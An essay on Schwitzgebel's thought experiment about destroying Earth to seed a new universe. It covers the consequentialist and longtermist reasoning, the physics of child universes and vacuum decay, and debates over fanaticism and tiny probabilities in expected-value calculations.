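# Destroying humanity's future to create a separate, better world: can it be justified, and how does it differ from reducing existential risk?

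## What is the choice, and where does it come from?

In the black hole thought experiment, someone can flip a switch that destroys the Earth and creates a new universe in which intelligent life will arise. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, presented it in a blog post of 13 April 2023, *The Black Hole Objection to Longtermism and Consequentialism*. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Schwitzgebel argues that if either view is correct, it would be morally good to flip the switch, and he means this as an objection to both.

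The case belongs to the ethics of human extinction, the study of how bad the end of humanity would be and why. It is related to the older replacement argument, the objection that utilitarianism would permit killing everyone if beings with at least as much well-being replaced them.

### The physicist and the switch

Schwitzgebel starts from some cosmological theories in which black holes seed new universes, each with its own period of rapid early expansion and its own vast number of galaxies. Such a universe would be causally cut off from ours. Schwitzgebel then imagines that people could deliberately make such a black hole, but only by sacrificing the Earth. They might have to crash the planet into something, or a small black hole might harmlessly dissipate while one large enough to work would swallow us.

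The choice falls to one of the world's leading high-energy physicists, who runs a very expensive project that closes tomorrow. If the physicist launches a certain process tonight, it will irreversibly create the black hole, which will quickly destroy the Earth. If the physicist does nothing, probably no one will ever create it. A project with this potential may never be approved again before humanity dies out, and if one is, it will likely have safety protocols that prevent black holes. The deadline matters because without it, the sensible course would be to wait and think for another century or so.

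Schwitzgebel is explicit that the choice kills the physicist, everyone the physicist knows, every other human being, and every plant and animal. It also destroys the planet, and with it the chance that some later species, or some AI, might replace or improve on us. The physicist breaks every promise he or she ever made and becomes by far the worst mass murderer in history.

The other side of the choice is a universe at least as large as ours, with at least as many galaxies and the same general laws of physics. Schwitzgebel estimates its value at at least a billion times that of the Earth's whole future, based on guesses he considers conservative about how common intelligent life is.

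### The views under attack

The objection depends on some details of consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry describes a family of theories modelled on the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. These classic utilitarians held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than any other act open to the agent, and that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. On this theory, breaking a promise is wrong only because of how it affects people afterwards, and in the black hole case nobody survives to suffer from the broken promises.

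Classic utilitarianism includes more than consequentialism, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eleven separate claims in it, including that rightness depends on the total good rather than the average, that everyone's good counts, and counts equally, and that the value of an outcome does not depend on who is judging it. A philosopher could reject any of these and still be a consequentialist of some sort, so the black hole case does not trouble every consequentialist to the same degree. In the comments under his post, Schwitzgebel describes his target as "standard-issue" utilitarianism and longtermism.

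Few real choices have guaranteed outcomes, so they are usually compared by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and the certainty of saving one. The first option has an expected value of 100 lives and the second of one life, so the first is better by this measure, even though it has a 90% chance of saving nobody. By the same reasoning, if extinction would destroy enough value, even a small reduction in its probability can be worth more than a large, certain benefit of an ordinary kind.

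In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They contrast it with familiar appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty, which cover decades or perhaps a century, while longtermists consider thousands or even millions of years. Schwitzgebel uses the word for more radical views, which consider millions or billions of years.

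Schwitzgebel grants that a longtermist need not be a consequentialist. Someone could believe that the far future matters enormously and that there are things one may not do to improve it. He still applies the objection to longtermists, because almost everyone gives consequences substantial weight, and here the long-term goods are so much larger than the short-term ones. But the objection is weaker against longtermism than against consequentialism, because a consequentialist can appeal only to consequences.

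The practical side of this thinking is the effort to reduce existential risk. This is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could be, though exact definitions differ. According to Coleman and colleagues, several experts think advanced technologies are the most likely causes of human extinction this century, through nuclear war, runaway climate change, engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. They cite a survey in which 80 specialists gave a median estimate of 6% for the chance of extinction this century.

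### Parfit's three outcomes

Why think that extinction is in a class of its own, and not just the largest item on a list of disasters? The usual starting point is a comparison on the last pages of Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit (1984) asks his readers to consider three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people now alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

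A war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, and anyone who simply counts deaths will agree with them. He believed that the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone is very much greater.

His reason is that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, while the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. If civilisation's whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken up a fraction of a second. After a war that killed 99% of people, the survivors could rebuild and the rest of that history could still happen, whereas a war that killed everyone would prevent it.

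Parfit thought two very different groups would share his view. Classical utilitarians would, because extinction vastly reduces the possible sum of happiness. He reports that Sidgwick considered destroying mankind by far the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares instead about the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a wholly just world-wide community, which Sidgwick called the ideal goods. They would find extinction terrible because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries.

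Parfit was right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked samples of the British and American public to make a version of the comparison, with 80% of humanity dying in the middle outcome instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans thought the second difference, between 80% dying and everyone dying, was greater. The figures rose to 50% and 39% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% and 67% when they described a long future without war or crime, in which people were much happier than today.

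The researchers also tested a version in which the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. The share of British participants who found the complete catastrophe uniquely bad doubled to 47%. The American share rose only to 29%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate death and suffering, which are nearly as great when 80% of people die as when everyone does, and that they consider the long-term future mainly when someone points it out.

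### The puzzle

In Parfit's third outcome, everyone dies and nothing takes humanity's place. The black hole case in effect adds a fourth, in which everyone dies but a universe begins that contains a billion times as much of whatever made our future worth having. Where does this fourth outcome rank among the other three?

A classical utilitarian would seemingly rank this trade above peace. Utilitarians put extinction far below the other outcomes because future happiness is vast and counts in full, however distant it is and whoever enjoys it. The happiness of people in a new universe would then count in full too, and there would be far more of it than if the Earth were preserved. To reject the trade, a utilitarian would apparently have to say that some happiness counts for less because of where it occurs or whose it is, which contradicts the argument against extinction. So the premise that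 makes extinction look like the worst possible outcome seems to support choosing it when doing so would create a larger future elsewhere.

Believers in the ideal goods face what I think is a weaker version of the same problem, though it is hard to escape entirely. A universe with enormous numbers of civilisations would very probably contain greater science and art than ours ever will, and perhaps more just societies, but it would not continue our own science or art. Whether this matters depends on whether one wants great achievements to exist or wants this particular history to continue, and Parfit's short passage leaves that open.

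Ordinary opinion seems to include both thoughts. Participants in the studies by Coleman and colleagues most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. A new universe full of strangers would not restore human progress or help the people who die, but it might satisfy a concern for future generations if they need not be ours. But the British and American participants came round to Parfit's view in the greatest numbers when they heard how good the future would be, and the physicist can offer a better one.

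### What the switch destroys, and what it leaves alone

The act destroys the Earth but leaves the rest of our universe as it was, and Schwitzgebel weighs the new universe against the value of all life on the Earth or deriving from it. If intelligent life is common enough in galaxies like ours to make the new universe so valuable, our own universe presumably has many other inhabitants already, and they survive. Much of the lopsidedness of the case comes from the physicist giving up one planet and its descendants in return for a whole universe. If the Earth instead holds the only intelligent life in our universe, the act removes all of it, but there is also less reason to expect much life in a new universe with the same laws.

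In another respect, the loss is larger than in Parfit's third outcome. A war that killed every human being could leave other animals alive, and some of their descendants might eventually become intelligent. The switch rules this out, along with whatever our own descendants might have done beyond the Earth, which could be a great deal if they would have spread to other stars.

Nothing from our universe passes to the new one, and the two have no contact after the second is created, so its inhabitants will never learn of the people who died for them. A commenter on the post, using the name Howard, complained that the physicist would be destroying all the Earth's great art and literature with no assurance that the new universe would have any. He added that the choice might be acceptable if there were a way to pass these things on.

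### Where Schwitzgebel stands

Schwitzgebel is "inclined to think" that flipping the switch, and so destroying the Earth to launch a new universe, would not be morally good. He is more strongly inclined to think so when the chance of success is only one in a million. He suspects that many readers, though not all, will share these inclinations. If they are right, either the consequentialist and longtermist reasoning is mistaken or its defenders have some way out. He considers several ways out but thinks none fits comfortably with the spirit of both views. He says the most natural response is for consequentialists and longtermists to accept their reasoning's conclusion, and to tolerate scepticism from people who would prefer them to be less willing to kill everyone, even hypothetically.

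The objection therefore depends on a judgement about a case, and a reader who does not share that judgement has no reason to accept it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) later discuss an argument of the same form in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. They agree that certain familiar ethical principles, together with reasonable scientific assumptions, would radically reduce the priority of human beings. One of them is tempted to accept this result, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify the principles.

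Schwitzgebel (2025) later argued, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, that we cannot be justified in believing that anything we can now do will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead. That argument concerns what we can know, whereas in the black hole case he assumes the physicist has the knowledge and asks whether it would be enough to justify the choice.

When a commenter asked what position he was arguing for, Schwitzgebel answered that he had no specific alternative in mind because he is sceptical of ambitious general moral theories. He accepts that we owe much more to people who already exist, and to those close to us socially and in space and time, than to very distant or future people. But he does not think we should be neutral about creating happy people, and suggests it would be good to create a universe full of them if doing so required no sacrifice.

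## Could a new universe be made, and would it be good?

Physicists have been discussing how to make a new universe since the 1980s, and in almost all of their proposals the old universe survives. The new one, called a child universe, would form within ours and then lose all causal contact with it. Nobody can carry out any of these proposals today, and some may be impossible, but they still help us judge how much of the black hole case comes from physics and how much Schwitzgebel has to assume.

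### Ten kilograms of false vacuum

Under the theory of inflation, making a universe would require only about 10 kilograms of material, as Guth explains in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*. The theory holds that the early universe went through a very brief period of exponential expansion. Physicists used to think that making a universe would take a universe's worth of material, because in the older version of the Big Bang theory, the ingredients of the visible universe one second after its beginning had far more mass than the visible universe has now.

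The only ingredient is a region of false vacuum, a state that contains a great deal of energy and can lose it only slowly. Its density stays the same when it expands. Guth imagines a chamber full of false vacuum and closed by a piston. When someone pulls the piston out, the chamber contains more false vacuum at the same density, and so more energy, which must come from the person pulling. The false vacuum therefore resists the expansion, so it has a negative pressure, p = −ρc², where ρ is its mass density and c is the speed of light.

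In general relativity, pressure has a gravitational effect as well as mass, and gravity slows the expansion of space at a rate proportional to ρ + 3p/c², where ρ is mass density and p is pressure. This sum is positive for ordinary matter. A false vacuum has negative pressure, p = −ρc², so the sum is −2ρ, gravity becomes repulsive, and the region grows exponentially. The false vacuum eventually decays into hot particles, and the region then develops much as our own universe did. Negative gravitational energy offsets the energy of the new matter, so energy is conserved.

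A rough calculation shows why the seed can be so light. A region of false vacuum inflates by itself only if its size exceeds roughly M/√V in the units that particle physicists use, where V is its energy density and M is the Planck mass, about a hundred-thousandth of a gram. The smallest such region has an energy of about V × (M/√V)³, or M³/√V, so a denser seed needs less mass. In *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, Linde (1991) gives a mass of about 100 kilograms for one common version of inflation and only a few Planck masses for another, in which inflation can start at much higher densities.

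Hossenfelder (2021), in *Can we make a new universe?*, says that nobody has any idea how to make even 10 kilograms of false vacuum. She notes that the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, works with the equivalent of about 10⁻²⁰ grams, which is too little by a factor of 10²⁴.

Creating a universe also faces an obstacle in principle. Farhi and Guth (1987), in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory*, showed that a spherical bubble of false vacuum that grows beyond a critical size must have emerged from an initial singularity, a place where the known laws of physics break down. Their proof covers almost all theories of matter that ignore quantum effects. A smaller bubble can form without a singularity, but it reaches a maximum size and then collapses. Many physicists suppose that there was a singularity at the Big Bang, but Guth notes that none seem to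 be available now.

Quantum mechanics may provide a way around this, because a quantum system can sometimes tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. A small bubble might tunnel into a large one that keeps growing. Guth and two colleagues estimated that, at the energies usually assumed, the probability of this is too small to distinguish from zero in any laboratory. It might be larger near the Planck scale, the extremely high energy at which physicists expect gravity to show quantum effects.

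Linde has doubts about this estimate because it assumes that the bubble has a very thin wall, which does not fit the standard versions of inflation, and that someone could make the small bubble. His own method gives a non-negligible probability only under special assumptions about particle physics and at temperatures close to the Planck scale. He concludes that the attempt would require a very good laboratory.

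### Monopoles and black holes as seeds

Another difficulty with the tunnelling proposal is that a small bubble starts to collapse as soon as it forms, so it has almost no time to tunnel. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* (Sakai, Nakao and colleagues, 2006) avoids this by starting with a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole. Many unified theories of physics predict monopoles, though nobody has detected one. In this model, the monopole has a core of false vacuum and can remain stable indefinitely. If it gains enough mass in a collision, or tunnels, the core begins to inflate.

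A singularity still appears, but in the experimenter's future, so the experiment doesn't require an existing one. Sakai and colleagues calculate that tunnelling would be reasonably likely at energies close to the Planck scale. They leave unclear whether the solution that relies on a collision would survive small disturbances.

The proposal closest to Schwitzgebel's case is in *The fate of black hole singularities* (Smolin 1994). According to general relativity, the matter that collapses into a black hole ends in a singularity. Smolin supposes instead that quantum effects make it bounce and expand again, out of our sight, as a new universe. He also supposes that the constants of physics change slightly and at random with each bounce. Universes with constants that favour black holes would then produce the most new universes, and after many generations almost all universes would have such constants.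 Smolin therefore makes the testable prediction that almost any small change to our constants would reduce the number of black holes or leave it the same.

If Smolin is right that black holes produce new universes, they form without any help from physicists. He estimates that our universe contains at least 10¹⁸ black holes, and that perhaps a hundred more form every second in the part we can observe. Sacrificing the Earth to make one more universe would add only about as many as dying stars already do every hundredth of a second. A utilitarian would still count the extra universe in full, but the physicist could not claim that there would be no new universes without the switch.

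Smolin's hypothesis is controversial. In *Cosmic Natural Selection*, Leonard Susskind objects that it requires the physical constants to change only very slightly at a bounce, even though the new universe would start at an enormous energy density. He also holds that black holes do not lose information, which is hard to reconcile with matter permanently leaving our universe through them.

### Does the Earth have to be sacrificed?

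The bubble would expand into space it creates itself, not into the laboratory. False vacuum has a lower pressure than the space around it, so the forces on the bubble's wall push inwards. The bubble can grow only because it distorts space so severely that it ends up on the far side of a wormhole, where the same forces make it larger. As it inflates, it soon separates from our space. Ansoldi, Guendelman and Shilon (2007), in *Stability, Singularities and Mass Thresholds in Child Universe Production*, conclude that the child universe's growth has no effect on the parent universe, where observers would at most see a black hole form.

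Other physicists who discuss these proposals agree. Linde says the process would not produce anything as spectacular as "a large hole in the ground". McCabe, in *How to create a universe*, adds that even a bubble outside a black hole would not engulf the laboratory, because of the difference in pressure. In the monopole proposal, the new universe lies behind the horizon of a black hole, which eventually evaporates.

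These black holes would be tiny, but the heavier ones would endanger people nearby. A 10-kilogram black hole would turn its whole mass into radiation almost immediately. By E = mc², this would release about 9 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy of roughly 200 megatons of TNT. The explosion would devastate a large area but not destroy the planet. A black hole of one Planck mass would release only about as much energy as burning a tank of petrol.

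The rule that the parent universe survives has one exception. Guendelman and Sakai (2008), in *The universe out of a breathing bubble*, studied bubbles whose walls contain exotic forms of matter or energy. Some of their solutions produce an ordinary child universe. In others, no black hole forms, and the bubble "eats up" the universe around it. Nobody knows whether such walls can exist. If they can, the result would be much worse than in the black hole case, because the destruction would spread beyond one planet.

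So no proposal requires sacrificing the Earth in particular. The seeds with a definite mass range from a few Planck masses to about 100 kilograms, while the Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. Schwitzgebel explicitly presents the sacrifice as an assumption ("let's further suppose"). Even if creating a universe required a black hole with the mass of a planet, people capable of making one could presumably use Mars.

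This does not stop the case from working as a test of moral principles, because a principle that implies it would be right to destroy the Earth under certain conditions does so whether or not those conditions ever arise. But it does affect what someone who wanted more universes should do in practice. They would have good reason to keep the Earth safe while physicists continued their work, since physicists might eventually find a way to create a universe without destroying the Earth.

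### Vacuum decay

Physicists take seriously one process that would destroy everything it reached, called vacuum decay, but it would be a very poor way to create a new world. Our vacuum may be a false one, meaning that a state of lower energy is available. If some region fell into that state, it would release a great deal of energy and cause the space around it to change too. The change would spread at almost the speed of light and would alter particles and forces so much that ordinary chemistry could not exist. A bubble of vacuum decay can expand into its surroundings because it contains less energy than they do, whereas Guth's bubble contains more and cannot push outwards.

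Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia found in 1980 that gravity would probably make the inside of a vacuum decay bubble collapse, which weakens the hope that new kinds of life would eventually arise there. If it did collapse, vacuum decay would do far more harm than the switch in the black hole case and would produce no new universe to make up for it.

The result is happier in Stephen Baxter's novel *Manifold: Time*, where the destruction of our universe gives rise to others. That would still be a much larger sacrifice than in Schwitzgebel's scenario, where only one planet is destroyed.

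Vacuum decay may not be possible. *Vacuum Decay* reports what its authors believe is the first structured survey of experts on the question. Twenty physicists from 17 institutions replied (a 19% response rate), and 85% of them had published on the subject. On average, they gave a 46% probability that our vacuum is only metastable, meaning it could in principle decay, though it could last for an extremely long time.

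Respondents were sharply divided, which the average doesn't show. Seven gave probabilities of 10% or less, seven gave between 70% and 95%, and six chose 50%. Three of those six said a definite prediction was impossible. Most respondents agreed that the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, predicts metastability, but they disagreed about whether to trust it at energies far beyond any that physicists have tested.

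Survey respondents also estimated the probability that, if our vacuum is metastable, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it decay. The average answer was 19%. Eleven of the 20 said 0%, most often because they thought the decay would already have happened naturally, while five answered between 90% and 100%. Among respondents who had published on vacuum decay and rated their own answers highly, the average was 36%.

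Multiplying the two main averages gives a probability of about 9%, but this number means very little, because each average combines groups that disagree about which physics to use, and a few different answers in a sample of 20 would change it considerably. Some physicists refused to take part because they feared the media would use the results to portray particle accelerators as dangerous, and the researchers who ran the survey suspect the same fear may have led some respondents to give lower numbers. The researchers do not consider the results relevant to any current or planned experiment. Respondents who thought decay was possible generally expected it to be very difficult to cause, even for a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy.

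### What would the new universe be like?

A child universe can be good only if something can live in it. Schwitzgebel assumes that it would have the same general laws as ours. Linde gives some support for this, but only when inflation starts at a fairly low energy density. If it starts at a high enough density, he expects inflation to continue forever and produce regions with every possible kind of physical law. The lightest seeds are also the densest, so the universes that need the least material would be the hardest to predict.

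Smolin's universes would have slightly different constants, and some changes could matter a lot. According to Smolin, doubling the difference in mass between the neutron and the proton would prevent the two from binding together as they do in heavy hydrogen, which would drastically alter how stars develop. If the new universe turned out to be barren, it would never contain anything good or bad, and the physicist would have killed everyone for no benefit.

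A universe with life in it might be worse than a barren one. Some people whose main concern is preventing suffering argue that creating universes would be very bad, even if they also contained a great deal of happiness. A universe like ours would have famines, plagues and genocides, and on many of its planets animals would starve or be killed by predators. Many people doubt that a good God created our world because it contains such suffering, and the same objection would apply to anyone who knowingly created another world like it.

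Part of the argument is that it is worse to create a life of suffering than to fail to create a happy one. Another part is that the decision would be made by people able to create universes, who would probably have led fairly comfortable lives and might not appreciate how bad the worst lives are.

Schwitzgebel considers a related reply that consequentialists could give, that intelligent beings might on average have lives of zero or negative value. He thinks this would mean either that we would be better off if we had never existed, which he finds too dark, or that humanity is a lucky exception among miserable aliens, which he finds unjustified.

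But there is a third option, because the physicist is comparing the entire history of every planet in the new universe with only the remaining history of the Earth. Animals here have already been through hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation, and no choice made now can undo this. The Earth's future could be much better than its past, especially if people continue to cure diseases and one day learn to help wild animals. Life on each new planet would have to start from the beginning. So someone could think that the Earth's future is worth having but that the whole history of a typical planet is not, without believing that humanity is special.

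Whether a new universe would be good depends largely on how long its civilisations last. If many flourish for a billion years, their happiness could outweigh the long period of animal suffering before them, at least on views that allow happiness to outweigh suffering. If most destroy themselves soon after discovering nuclear physics, their happiness probably would not outweigh that suffering.

Schwitzgebel's estimate that the new universe would be worth a billion times the Earth's future assumes that its planets are, on average, good places. If they are even slightly bad on average, the universe is so large that the physicist would be giving up the Earth to create something very bad overall.

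Others are more relaxed about making universes. When the science writer Zeeya Merali asked Eduardo Guendelman, a co-author of two of the papers above, whether the ethics troubled him, he said no and compared the decision to having a child knowing that its life will contain pain as well as joy. Nobuyuki Sakai, who worked on the monopole proposal, told her that society should worry about the question in the future, but that any experiment was decades away. The astronomer Avi Loeb has suggested ranking civilisations by how well they can reproduce the conditions that led to their existence, which would put those able to create universes at the top. This ranking measures technical ability, so a civilisation at the top could still create a terrible universe.

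Guendelman's comparison does show a problem with the strictest version of the argument from suffering. Some children born next year will almost certainly have terrible lives, and few people conclude that everyone should stop having children. Anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can justify creating extreme suffering would apparently have to conclude this, and some would accept it. A weaker version is harder to dismiss. It holds that anyone who creates a universe should have good grounds for expecting its inhabitants to live well. Parents usually have such grounds, because they know a lot about human lives and will be there to look after the child. The creators of a universe would know of only one inhabited planet and could not look after anyone in the new universe.

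### Nobody here could help

McCabe explains that a child universe has no contact with ours because nothing can travel through the wormhole between them. Linde considers whether the creators could leave a message. Inflation would stretch anything they wrote so much that for billions of years the inhabitants would live in the corner of a single letter. The only method he can think of is to encode the message in the new universe's laws of physics by controlling its initial conditions. The creators might therefore have some influence at the beginning, but none afterwards.

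The creators of a new universe could not find out what they had made. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to detect, because it would be behind a horizon that later disappears. The only possibility they offer is that information might escape in the black hole's radiation, as Stephen Hawking had recently argued, but they call this uncertain. Unless it does, nobody here could tell a flourishing universe from a barren or hellish one. People normally try something dangerous on a small scale first, watch what happens and stop if it goes badly. The physicist in the black hole case would have to rely entirely on theory, because even a thousand earlier attempts would provide no evidence of how the inhabitants' lives had gone.

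The Earth's future is uncertain too, but people will be here to notice when things go wrong and try to fix them. This is one source of option value, the value of keeping choices open until we know more. Even someone with no special attachment to the Earth therefore has a reason to prefer a future we can still influence.

But this reason has limits. The new universe might have inhabitants who could cure diseases and overthrow tyrants as well as we can, without our help. Our absence would matter most on planets where animals suffer and no intelligent species ever evolves to help them, and on planets where the intelligent species causes the suffering. After creating the universe, nobody on Earth could find out how common such planets were, and in the black hole case nobody would be left to try.

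## Does expected value favour destroying Earth?

The simplest expected-value calculation favours destroying Earth. Schwitzgebel's *The Black Hole Objection to Longtermism and Consequentialism* assigns Earth's future a value of X and a new universe a value of a billion X, and supposes that the switch has a one-in-a-million chance of working. If the physicist does nothing, the expected value is X. If the physicist flips the switch, Earth's future is lost, and the new universe has an expected value of 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000X, which is 1,000X. Flipping the switch is a thousand times better by this measure, even though it will almost certainly kill everyone and create nothing.

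The two options would be equal in expected value if the chance of success were one in a billion. This threshold assumes a billion-to-one ratio in value between the two outcomes, which longtermists have good reason to dispute.

### A great future for humanity

X is tiny compared with the value of a universe only if our descendants are unlikely to spread very far. Schwitzgebel considers the possibility that they do, and generously assumes that their lives would then be worth as much as the whole new universe, V. If q is the chance that humanity reaches such a future and p is the chance that the switch works, flipping it has an expected value of pV and doing nothing has an expected value of qV. This ignores futures in which we stay near the Earth, because they are worth so little by comparison. Flipping therefore has the higher expected value only if p is greater than q.

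Schwitzgebel sets q at 10% and finds that the physicist should still flip the switch, because flipping is worth V and doing nothing is worth 0.1V. But he assumes that the new universe is certain to appear. If the switch has a one-in-a-million chance of working, flipping is worth only 0.000001V, and doing nothing is worth 100,000 times as much.

The two calculations can't both be right about the same Earth. If humanity has a 10% chance of a future worth V, then X is at least a tenth of V, far more than a billionth. Anyone who accepts the original ratio must think the chance of such a future is at most one in a billion. Many longtermists are much more hopeful, which is a large part of why they want to prevent extinction. They can therefore reject the one-in-a-million version more easily than the other, even though it sounds more embarrassing for them.

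They do need q to be reasonably high. In his later paper against longtermism, Schwitzgebel supposes a 1% chance that humanity nearly eliminates the risk of extinction within 10,000 years, followed by a 1% chance per million years that it dies out or loses the values we hope to pass on. The chance of getting through a billion years is 1% × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 2.3 million. He considered these numbers generous, but he was using them to make a different point, about how quickly the effects of our actions fade. A physicist who used them for q would have to flip even the one-in-a-million switch.

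The comparison between p and q also assumes that nobody else would settle our universe. Suppose that a universe like ours produces, on average, N other civilisations that would go on to fill it. If they arise at random, the chance that there are none is e⁻ᴺ, where e is about 2.718. Saving the Earth then adds only q × e⁻ᴺ × V, because in every other case someone else fills the universe. A switch that works adds (1 − e⁻ᴺ) × V. With q at 10%, the one-in-a-million switch wins only if N is more than about 11.5, but a switch that is certain to work wins if N is more than about 0.1. So longtermists can reject the one-in-a-million switch even if several other civilisations would spread across our universe, but they can reject the certain one only if they think a universe like ours would usually have nobody else to fill it.

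Sparing the Earth also leaves later generations a chance to make a universe, which is unlikely but not impossible in Schwitzgebel's case. Let r be the chance that they make one without destroying the Earth. Doing nothing is then worth (q + r)V, so destroying the Earth has the higher expected value only if p is greater than q + r. If our descendants would make n universes, p has to be greater than q + rn. With q at 10% and r at 1%, ninety universes are enough to make waiting as good as a switch that is certain to work. A civilisation that could make universes out of a few kilograms of material might well make more than ninety.

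### Where would the probabilities come from?

The philosopher P. D. Magnus objected in the comments under Schwitzgebel's post that no evidence could fix these numbers. He argued that even if our evidence favours the view that black holes lead to other universes, it doesn't narrow the probability enough to support a calculation, so the answer will mostly reflect the probability someone started with. If the thought experiment stipulates that the evidence settles the matter, Magnus isn't sure what his intuitions about it are, because it is so far from the real world.

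Another commenter, chinaphil, suggested that a guess of one in a million could be wrong by 20 orders of magnitude. An error of only three orders of magnitude would be enough to make the options equal in the original calculation.

Schwitzgebel replied to Magnus that if we are cautious about assigning probabilities, we have no warrant for launching the black hole or for planning the distant future. If we are more liberal, we may rely on our best physical theory, which could turn out to give certain black holes a nearly 100% chance of seeding a universe. He added that longtermists normally work with credences, a person's own degrees of confidence, so they have to make do with their best guesses. Magnus replied that credences have the same problem unless there is enough evidence to bring people who started with different guesses to roughly the same number.

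This dilemma works better against someone who multiplies guesses about the next billion years than against someone who wants to prevent pandemics or nuclear war, because we have records of past pandemics and wars, but nobody has observed the far side of a black hole. A person could consistently refuse to act on p and still act on estimates of what will happen this century. But this defence of work on existential risk relies on the nearer future, so it gives up much of what makes longtermism distinctive.

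Even in his later paper against longtermism, Schwitzgebel allows that if we could obliterate the Earth, it would be reasonable to think that doing so would probably make the distant future much worse. He is judging destruction with nothing to compensate for it, whereas the physicist would also have some chance of creating a universe. His judgement gives us a reason to think the loss is real, but we can't tell whether the trade is worth it without knowing p.

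### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Someone could accept all the numbers and still think it absurd to kill everyone for a one-in-a-million chance. Philosophers discuss such choices under the name "fanaticism". *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines this as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, however large, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept this claim, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than v/ε.

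Wilkinson's main example is a choice about how to donate $2,000. One charity distributes bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the research would make infinitely many blissful lives possible with this donation but not without it. By expected value, the research is the better choice even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

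The physicist's choice is mild by this standard. People buy insurance and wear seat belts because of risks not much larger than one in a million. But the same reasoning extends to any nonzero probability, however small. A fanatic who refuses to flip the switch at one in 10¹⁰⁰ would flip it if the new universe were good enough. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) formulates the view to cover disasters too, which means a fanatic must also give great weight to a tiny chance that the new universe is a hell.

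The obvious objection is that this is unbelievable. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are very poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In other studies, many people treated a 1% chance of permanent harm from an operation as no risk at all, or would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, accepts that we shouldn't rely on first impressions, but says that anti-fanatical convictions become stronger when we reflect. If he is right, the studies Wilkinson cites don't explain those convictions away, since people would presumably correct the mistakes in those studies after thinking about the numbers.

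Bradley Monton raises a different objection, that we only live once. One defence of maximising expected value is that someone who takes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value. But one person's life is too short for this to work with very small probabilities. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so even fanatical choices will eventually succeed if enough people make them.

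This reply could help the physicist if many planets faced the same choice. Suppose a billion planets each have a switch that destroys the planet and has a one-in-a-million chance of creating a universe worth a billion planets. If everyone flips their switch, they destroy a billion planets and create about a thousand such universes, so flipping does well as a policy for all of them. But if ours is the only switch, there will be no later attempts whose gains could make up for a failure.

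### The devil's tickets

The main argument for fanaticism is that the alternatives are also very hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The trade looks excellent, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die without getting any extra life.

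The same thing could happen to the physicist. The switch might at first be certain to create a universe, with the devil offering trades that each make the universe ten times better but 0.1% less likely to appear. After about 13,800 trades, the chance that a universe appears would be down to one in a million.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory about the value of uncertain options must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, implies that all of the trades are worth taking. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas set aside non-transitive theories and examine the drawbacks of the other two kinds.

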